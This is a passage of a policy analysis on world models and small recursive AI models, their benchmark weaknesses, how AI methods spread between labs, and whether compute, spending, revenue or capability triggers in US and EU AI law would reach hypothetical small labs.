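Researchers close to LeCun have written openly about the weaknesses of these systems. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, tested several world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position. One of them, *LeWorldModel* (2026), also from LeCun and colleagues, has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than some larger models. It succeeded 94% of the time under conditions like those in its training data.

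In a separate robustness test, LeWorldModel and a similar model each succeeded 50.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the background colour, both success rates fell to 6%. The background doesn't affect how the block moves, so the models had evidently learned something about the scene's appearance that they should have ignored.

World models also have trouble with new goals. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether a model trained to push the T-shaped block can avoid it instead. The model does poorly, even though the task requires only simple navigation with familiar positions and movements. Other types of world model failed in similar ways when researchers recombined familiar parts.

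Long plans are another weak point. Researchers reproducing LeWorldModel found that it reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this gap to how the planner scores possible plans, and concludes that the model itself already contains what it needs. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that planning works only when the target is near the end of the sequence the model predicts. Predicting all the way to the target extended the useful range to at least 20 steps.

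If the planner is the problem, someone could make an existing world model much more capable by giving it a better planner, without further training. A dangerous-capability test that used one poor planner would then underestimate the model, so testers should try several planners.

The evidence on brittleness is mixed, and much of it comes from small models in simple simulations. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found that planners using V-JEPA models kept about nine-tenths of their usual success on a manipulation task left out of training. A planner using a rival video model, VideoPrism, completed only 5 of 40 attempts. More training data might well fix the background-colour problem. But sabotaging a chemical plant would require following a long plan and working in a place the model had never seen, two of the things these systems do worst.

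### What drives the small recursive models' scores

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model hidden puzzles from the original version, ARC-AGI-1, and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The model solved 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The 32% score was impressive for the model's size, but ARC Prize did not consider the 2% score meaningful progress.

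Sapient had credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details. ARC Prize tested this by changing one part of the system at a time:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of the original.
- Letting the model refine its answer once raised its score by 13 points, and a limit of eight rounds doubled the score it got with one.
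- Training only on examples from the 400 puzzles used for evaluation, and leaving out 560 others, reduced the score from 41% to 31%.

The last result shows that the model learned most of what it needed from the puzzles it was about to solve. It also receives an identification number for each one and cannot attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training data.

The Tiny Recursive Model has a similar limitation. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won ARC Prize's top research award in 2025. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) later found that replacing a puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one cut the published model's accuracy to zero. Voting over 1,000 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points. Most of the model's accuracy came from the first round of refinement, so there is little sign that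 such a model could become much more capable by running for longer.

### Language models on similar tasks

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The small recursive models were therefore competitive that year with one of the best language models, at a tiny fraction of the cost. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% (ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The small models are still remarkably efficient, but their scores are no longer competitive.

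Language models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 99.9%. Scores depend a good deal on the test setup. Mowshowitz's post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

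ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. It had built a small world model in symbols. This makes it harder to argue that language models cannot learn how a new environment works. It does not refute LeCun's view that understanding the physical world takes something else, because these games are abstract and turn-based.

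Robots are a better test of LeCun's view. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored attempts.

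This result is not directly comparable with RoboJEPA's 27%, because one comes from a simulated humanoid doing ten tasks and the other from a real arm moving one object. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models and dedicated robot designs on the same index, with language models first and second. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

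A Chinese news report from October, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes more mixed results. In a simulated test called RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One of the language models recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

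The results also depend on the rest of the system. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. A latent world model could eventually become part of such a controller, and then LeCun's approach would complement language models instead of replacing them.

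### Why these scores reveal little about severe harm

None of these tests measures dangerous capability. The recursive models scored well on a narrow task. They solved a third of a set of puzzles after training on examples from each, which brings them no closer to finding a flaw in a computer network. A robot arm that moves cups has a physical skill, but planting a bomb or growing a virus also takes knowledge that moving cups does not require.

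Low scores are just as poor a guide to danger, because they can make a capable system look harmless. GPT-5.5 failed almost completely on the games in ARC-AGI-3, yet it could write software, explain chemistry and use a computer.

Developers can test language models more directly for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Those results are much better reasons for concern than a high puzzle score. Latent world models have no equivalent results because nobody has built the tests. The case that they are far from dangerous therefore rests on how badly they still do at basic tasks. That is reasonable evidence about today's models, but it doesn't show how suddenly they might improve.

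### Would the largest developers take over a breakthrough?

One argument for not worrying too much about gaps in the rules is that if an alternative-paradigm lab found a much better method, bigger companies would soon adopt it and get further with it because they have more chips. Regulators are already watching those companies.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest version of the reasoning behind this. They write a model's performance p as:

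p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h turns money into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods.

Any improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the **access effect**). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. An improvement also gives developers more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the **performance effect**).

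An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and multiply each developer's compute by the gain in efficiency to find what it is worth in today's terms:

| Gain in efficiency | Large developer (10^26 FLOP) | Startup (10^24 FLOP) | Small group (10^22 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 10-fold | **10^27** | 10^25 | 10^23 |
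| 1,000-fold | 10^29 | **10^27** | 10^25 |
| 100,000-fold | 10^31 | 10^29 | **10^27** |

The figures in bold mark when each developer first reaches the dangerous ability. The large developer reaches it long before the others, which gives governments time to test its models and prepare defences. By the time the small group reaches it, the large developer has far stronger models and could use them to find and fix the software flaws that the small group's model might exploit.

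This order assumes that gains arrive in steps and that everyone shares them. If a single discovery produced the whole 100,000-fold gain and everyone learned of it, all three developers would reach dangerous capability at the same time. If only the small group knew, it would get there before the large developer. Byrnes's scenario is close to this last case, so the model of Pilz and colleagues does not refute it.

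Pilz and colleagues discuss some exceptions. If performance hits a ceiling, the leaders stop gaining and smaller developers catch up, as happened years ago with software that reads handwritten digits. Smaller developers could also catch up through a method that gained nothing from extra compute, because a large company's chips would be no advantage. The Tiny Recursive Model, which did worse when its developer added layers, may be an early example. Defence may also fail in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. And some dangerous abilities may appear first in specialised models that need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP.

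### Work already under way at the largest developers

The big companies already have some relevant expertise. Several of the Meta researchers who built V-JEPA 2 have since produced RoboJEPA. If AMI Labs announced a major advance in latent world models, Meta would have people who understood it immediately. Google DeepMind announced Genie 2, which generates interactive worlds, in December 2024 and its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. Small recursive models are even easier to adopt, since anyone can download the code and repeat the training for a few hundred dollars.

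So the most powerful version of a new paradigm might well come from a company that already has safety staff, a published framework and regular contact with regulators. That would help, but the rules might still not cover the new model. California's risk-assessment duties would not apply to a large developer's new model if it used less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU also classifies each model separately. RoboJEPA's largest world model used just under 10^23 FLOP, not counting the training of the ready-made network that processes its video, and it generates no text. Meta's size therefore does not bring RoboJEPA under the EU's general-purpose rules.

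If scaling up the new method worked, a large developer would probably cross the thresholds to get the extra performance. Until then, officials who already knew of the company could at least ask what it was building.

### How quickly earlier methods spread

Two methods behind today's language models give some idea of how long an inventor's lead lasts.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google released its own influential language model, BERT, that October. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and Google opened its rival, Bard, to the public only in March 2023. Google had invented the transformer and had enormous computing power, but it still followed a much smaller company. OpenAI had by then raised large sums from Microsoft, so it fits the pattern in Pilz and colleagues' model only because it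 had become a large developer itself.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to a correct answer, spread much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and it hid most of the model's written reasoning. DeepSeek showed a similar model on 20 November, and Google released a reasoning model in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing the method, and ARC Prize published an analysis of R1 nine days later. Anthropic released its own reasoning model in February.

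| | Transformer | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| First public appearance | June 2017, with a full description | September 2024, with few details |
| First major model from another developer | June 2018 | November 2024 |
| Time between them | 12 months | About 2 months |

Secrecy therefore gave OpenAI very little extra time once the product was public. Knowing that a method works helps competitors reproduce it, and employees who change jobs take methods with them. OpenAI's full lead was longer, though, because it began before the release. Press reports in November 2023 described an early reasoning project at the company called Q*, so it may have had a version of the idea about a year before anyone else showed one. A lab that released nothing could stay ahead for longer still. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers now publish far less than they did in 2019, which makes it harder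 for smaller competitors to catch up. A small lab could likewise keep its own methods from the leading developers.

Both cases probably make catching up look easier than it would be after a change of paradigm. DeepSeek and Google could add reasoning training to language models they already had. A company that had to replace those models would need different data, new software and staff who understood the approach. The cases are also a biased sample, because methods become famous only if they spread. Earlier startups that tried other approaches, such as Numenta (founded in 2005) and Vicarious (founded in 2010 and bought by Alphabet in 2022), never overtook the mainstream, but a few disappointments are weak evidence about the next attempt.

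A lead of a few months would matter mainly if the new model were dangerous, because that could be long enough for someone to steal it, misuse it or publish its parameters. Competitors could not undo that damage by catching up. Lab B could also keep selling its model after OpenAI and Google caught up, and it would still be outside California's law while they tested their own versions.

All this is more reassuring if the discovery comes from a lab like Lab A than if it comes from Lab B. Lab A needs huge amounts of compute and data to get the most from its approach, and the largest developers have more of both, so they would have a good chance of overtaking it. Lab B doesn't need huge amounts of either, and its $70,000 training run could produce a dangerous model before any large developer knew the method existed.

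## Which other legal triggers would reach these labs, and at what cost?

A compute threshold low enough to cover a $70,000 training run would also cover thousands of harmless projects. Lawmakers could choose a different trigger, which is the fact about a company or model that brings it under a law. The main candidates are a company's spending, its revenue and the measured abilities of its models. Some campaigners would keep a compute limit but set it much lower and also control the supply of chips.

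### The argument over compute

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked in the White House, made an early case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in spring 2024. He mainly argues that a threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because it is a cost. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though US law regulates them differently according to their capital. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about 1/18 as many parameters, and a Sakana AI method that needs very little compute because it merges existing models.

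Ball concludes that regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon build equally capable models with less compute. If they leave it where it is, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would prefer to adapt existing law and develop standards for testing models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from that autumn, accepts that compute is a crude measure of risk but argues that the alternatives are worse. It says that someone has to choose which models to test, because testing all of them would ruin many startups and mostly waste time. A threshold based on user numbers would take effect only after a model's release, which may be too late. To cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, the article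 suggests that a law could also include any model with abilities similar to those of models above it.

Ball and Transformer are partly discussing different problems. The Transformer article predicts that a dangerous ability will first appear in the models trained with the most compute. It deliberately leaves aside what happens as the ability spreads to smaller models, which is much of what worries Ball. Under a new paradigm, a dangerous ability might appear first in a small model, contrary to the article's assumption.

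The article's suggestion about similar abilities would cover Lab B, much as designation can in the EU. The article also argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That reassurance would not apply to Lab B, which spent about the price of an expensive car.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A year later, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead, as American law often does with banks and insurers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

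The sample wording fits labs that take other approaches unusually well. It covers training on natural language "or other modalities" if the developer's stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can reason or adapt across many fields at least as well as a typical person. AMI Labs would find it hard to deny such an aim. The wording also avoids the question of whether a list of numbers shows "generality of output".

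A law that covers a company can cover everything the company does. Meta's RoboJEPA falls below the current compute thresholds, but such a law could require Meta to report any dangerous new ability it found in RoboJEPA, as it would for a large language model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a problem for compute-based laws. A company could use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a new model that stays below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is covered too, and how much human help in the discovery would change the answer. They wouldn't have to decide this if the law covered the company instead of the model.

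A company-based law can also require a developer to protect its methods. This matters a great deal for a new paradigm, because someone who stole Lab B's training method could make as many models as they liked for $70,000 each, whereas stealing the parameters of its model would give them only one.

The $1 billion threshold would probably miss all three labs. Lab A's training run cost about $280 million. If that was 40% of its computing budget, the share Kumar and Manning assume for the industry, the lab spent about $700 million on compute. It would then need another $300 million in staff and other costs in the same calendar year to reach the threshold. A $500 million threshold would probably cover Lab A. Lab B could run a thousand full-size experiments for $70 million, and Lab C's total revenue is only $50 million.

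A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their estimate) that the attempt would be obvious.

They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced models would create new risks. For everyone else, including a small company with a dangerous model, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would at least help no matter what kind of model an attacker used.

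### Revenue thresholds

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) propose exempting companies according to their sales. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that would benefit from such an exemption because it owns stakes in many AI startups and was an early investor in World Labs.

Their criticism of the alternatives is still useful. They argue that often nobody can say what a model cost to train, because several companies may have contributed. For example, one small DeepSeek model combined a language model from Meta with written reasoning produced by one of DeepSeek's own models. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the models involved may have cost close to $1 billion. Revenue is much easier to check, since companies already keep accounts, and a company with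 high revenue can afford lawyers.

Which companies are covered depends heavily on the level of the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion cut-off, which would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 because neither earned close to that much. They also mention a Colorado proposal with a $5 million cut-off, which would have covered many startups.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
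|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | None | $5 million | $50 million |
| Above $100 billion? | No | No | No |
| Above $5 million? | No | No, by a hair | Yes |

If lawmakers gradually lowered a revenue threshold, it would first cover Lab C, which makes videos for games and film sets. However low they set it, the threshold would not cover Lab A while that lab stayed in research.

Appenzeller and Perault could reply that this is intentional, because they want governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. That approach is reasonable for harms that grow with sales, such as a chatbot that misleads customers, but it works badly for a model that could do severe harm before anyone has bought it. A revenue test makes more sense for excusing small companies from expensive paperwork, which is roughly how California uses it, than for deciding who must tell the government about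 a dangerous model.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies to any model that performs above a set level on chosen tests, however its developer built it. It would cover Lab B as soon as someone ran the tests, but Lab A only if the tests suited a latent world model. It would not cover Lab C. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity use the same idea but work only for models that predict text.

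Ball and Ramakrishnan have three objections. Researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A dangerous ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. And if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to test. The last objection is especially serious for labs that take other approaches, because a lab with an unfamiliar design may be the only organisation that knows how to test its model properly.

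A regulator could reduce that problem by using one trigger for testing and another for stricter duties. For example, it might require dangerous-capability tests for any model on sale that matches a leading model on ordinary benchmarks. Outsiders can run those benchmarks, so Lab B could not avoid the law by staying ignorant of its model's abilities. Few models would need the expensive tests, which would also address much of Transformer's worry about startups.

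This would not work for Lab A, which sells nothing and has no benchmarks to match. A government could instead require any lab that spent more than a certain amount on training to let an evaluator examine its model. The spending threshold would only determine which labs were examined, and the evaluator would then have to work out what each model could do.

Even Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, though they would write such a rule cautiously because the evidence is uncertain. The rule would be a sensible backstop, but it would apply only after someone had built the model and recognised the danger.

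Capability levels could also determine when companies may build a model at all. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. To do this, officials would need to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, which would be very hard for the first model of a new kind.

### A much lower compute limit, with control of chips and research

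The nonprofit MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It combines several measures:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- advance reporting of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips
- restrictions on research that would make AI more capable or training more efficient, including work on new paradigms.

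The chip limit helps enforce the compute limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Anyone who wanted to break the ban sooner would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would be watching.

Lab B's run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is a twentieth of the ceiling. The lab would have to report the run, but if it didn't, inspectors might never find out, because 16 unmonitored chips could finish the run in about three months. Byrnes's imagined system, trained on ten H100s for a couple of weeks, would be too small to require a report.

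The research restrictions are therefore the part that would reach Lab B, because they would apply while the lab was still looking for its method, before it had a model to report. Without them, the compute ceiling would also become less effective over time. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a 10^24 ceiling in about two years if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, or in about four years if it fell threefold.

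The agreement's restrictions on research would burden ordinary science more than any other part of it. Liquid AI, Sapient and AMI Labs would all have to stop much of what they do, even if none of their models were dangerous. A university researcher trying to make training cheaper could face the same restrictions. Governments would have to decide which papers researchers could write, and enforcement would probably depend on informants, since chip inventories can't reveal new ideas.

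The compute rules would also have drawbacks. Sixteen H100s fill only two standard servers, so many university departments would have to move their equipment to monitored sites. Meta would have had to report V-JEPA 2 before training it. Lab C's video model used twice the compute ceiling and would be illegal without an exemption, while the more capable Lab B would only have to file a report.

MIRI accepts drawbacks like these because it thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If that is right, losing some years of research on efficient models matters little by comparison. Someone who thinks the danger is much less likely, or that governments would have time to react, will find the sacrifice absurd. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the disaster is, so no estimate of the drawbacks can settle it.

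A milder policy would ask cloud companies to report large customers. CSIS notes that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. Such reports could reveal a lab like Lab A, which needs about 140 million chip-hours, but Lab B's order would look like that of any other small business.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. The outline, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the whole industry advances.

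Some of this would help a great deal with Lab A. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block the training if the danger to the public was unacceptable. A lab could not avoid these rules by releasing nothing, which is how Lab A avoids the EU AI Act.

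That assumes Lab A counts as a frontier company. The principles apply to "frontier" models and the companies that build them, but Stanton's account gives no compute, revenue or capability threshold for either. Whether the principles covered a lab using a new paradigm would therefore depend on how Congress defined "frontier".

Anthropic has already proposed one definition. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that meet both of these conditions:

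- they develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Lab A easily meets the first condition but would meet the second only in a year when it spent over $1 billion. Labs B and C meet neither. The framework does not limit coverage to models that use language, so a well-funded world-model company could be covered. It also recommends that a government agency review the definition at least once a year, and says that a capability threshold may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

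A draft federal bill, last edited in September, uses similar numbers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers and calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, says the text doesn't mention Anthropic and still leaves some penalties blank. The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^25 operations, and has a separate $500 million revenue test. Lab A would be a frontier developer if its model were a foundation model, but the revenue test would presumably exempt it from the heavier duties. The bill wouldn't cover Lab B at all.

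A pacing rule based on capability levels could cover Lab B if it applied to every developer. In September, Amodei considered either limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a capability level without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that he now prefers capability levels, with a qualified agency in charge. If such a rule applied only to companies that already met the June definition, Lab B would stay outside it however capable its model was.

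Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of seeking rules that protect established companies from new competitors. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that the company tries hard to favour smaller competitors. He points out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

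This is a fair answer to the charge, but those exemptions would also leave out Lab B. Amodei himself argues for legislation on the grounds that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If he is right, Congress has a good reason not to exempt a company just because it is small.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that European law already contains some of what Amodei wants. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models can apply to Lab B because of what its model can do, while Anthropic's June definition would not cover the lab on that basis.

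### Laws that apply to any design

Many older laws apply regardless of how an AI model works. If Lab A's planner controls a robot arm and the arm breaks someone's wrist, the injured person can sue whether the software is a transformer, a JEPA or a few hundred lines of handwritten code.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that the claimant has no fair chance of proving the defect, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This could matter a good deal for a latent world model, whose predictions are lists of numbers that even its developer may struggle to explain.

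Some rules apply before an accident. EU machinery law requires a manufacturer to assess a robot's hazards before selling it. For high-risk uses, the EU AI Act imposes a separate set of duties, including risk management and human oversight. These depend on what a system is for, not on its training compute, so they would cover Lab A's model if an electricity company used it as a safety component of the grid, or if a manufacturer built it into a surgical robot.

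However, the EU has postponed those duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring and the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

American law is more scattered. State courts can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective robot, though they disagree about whether software sold on its own is a product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous household robot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so Lab B would face legal risk if it advertised safety tests it had never run, and much less if it ran no tests and made no claims about them.

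Most of these laws apply only once there is a product, a customer or a victim. Lab A has none of these while it stays in research. A thief who copied its model would not be its customer, and a court would first have to decide whether Lab A was responsible for what the thief did.

The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance, but it works best when the company could afford to pay. Lab B earns $5 million a year, so a $50 million claim would bankrupt it just as a $1 billion claim would. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the lab, it has little financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Lawmakers could require insurance, but an insurer would need some idea of the risk, and there is no history of claims over models like Lab A's.

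Governments could extend use-based rules to many more activities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this quickly becomes burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would have covered many harmless uses without requiring anyone to inspect Lab A.

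General law therefore works better alongside rules for developers than in place of them. Anthropic likewise says in its framework that following federal safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

### The triggers compared

Where an estimate exists, the last column shows the total number of parties a trigger would cover. There seems to be no separate estimate of how many of them are harmless.

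| Trigger | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably not | No | No | 5 to 10 US firms |
| Revenue over $100 billion | No | No | No | Very large companies only; no count |
| Revenue over $5 million | No | No, by a hair | Yes | Many startups; no count |
| Capability tests | Only if a suitable test exists | Yes | No | Thousands of evaluations if every new model needs one, according to Transformer |
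| MIRI's draft agreement | Banned | Must report its run; research restricted | Banned without an exemption | No count of firms, but at least 54 models were above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023 |
| Anthropic's June definition | Only if it spends over $1 billion a year | No | No | No count |
| Amodei's five principles | Depends on how Congress defines "frontier" | Depends on the definition | Very unlikely | No count |
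| Product, liability and consumer law | Mostly after sale or harm | Mostly after sale or harm | Mostly after sale or harm | Every company that sells a product |
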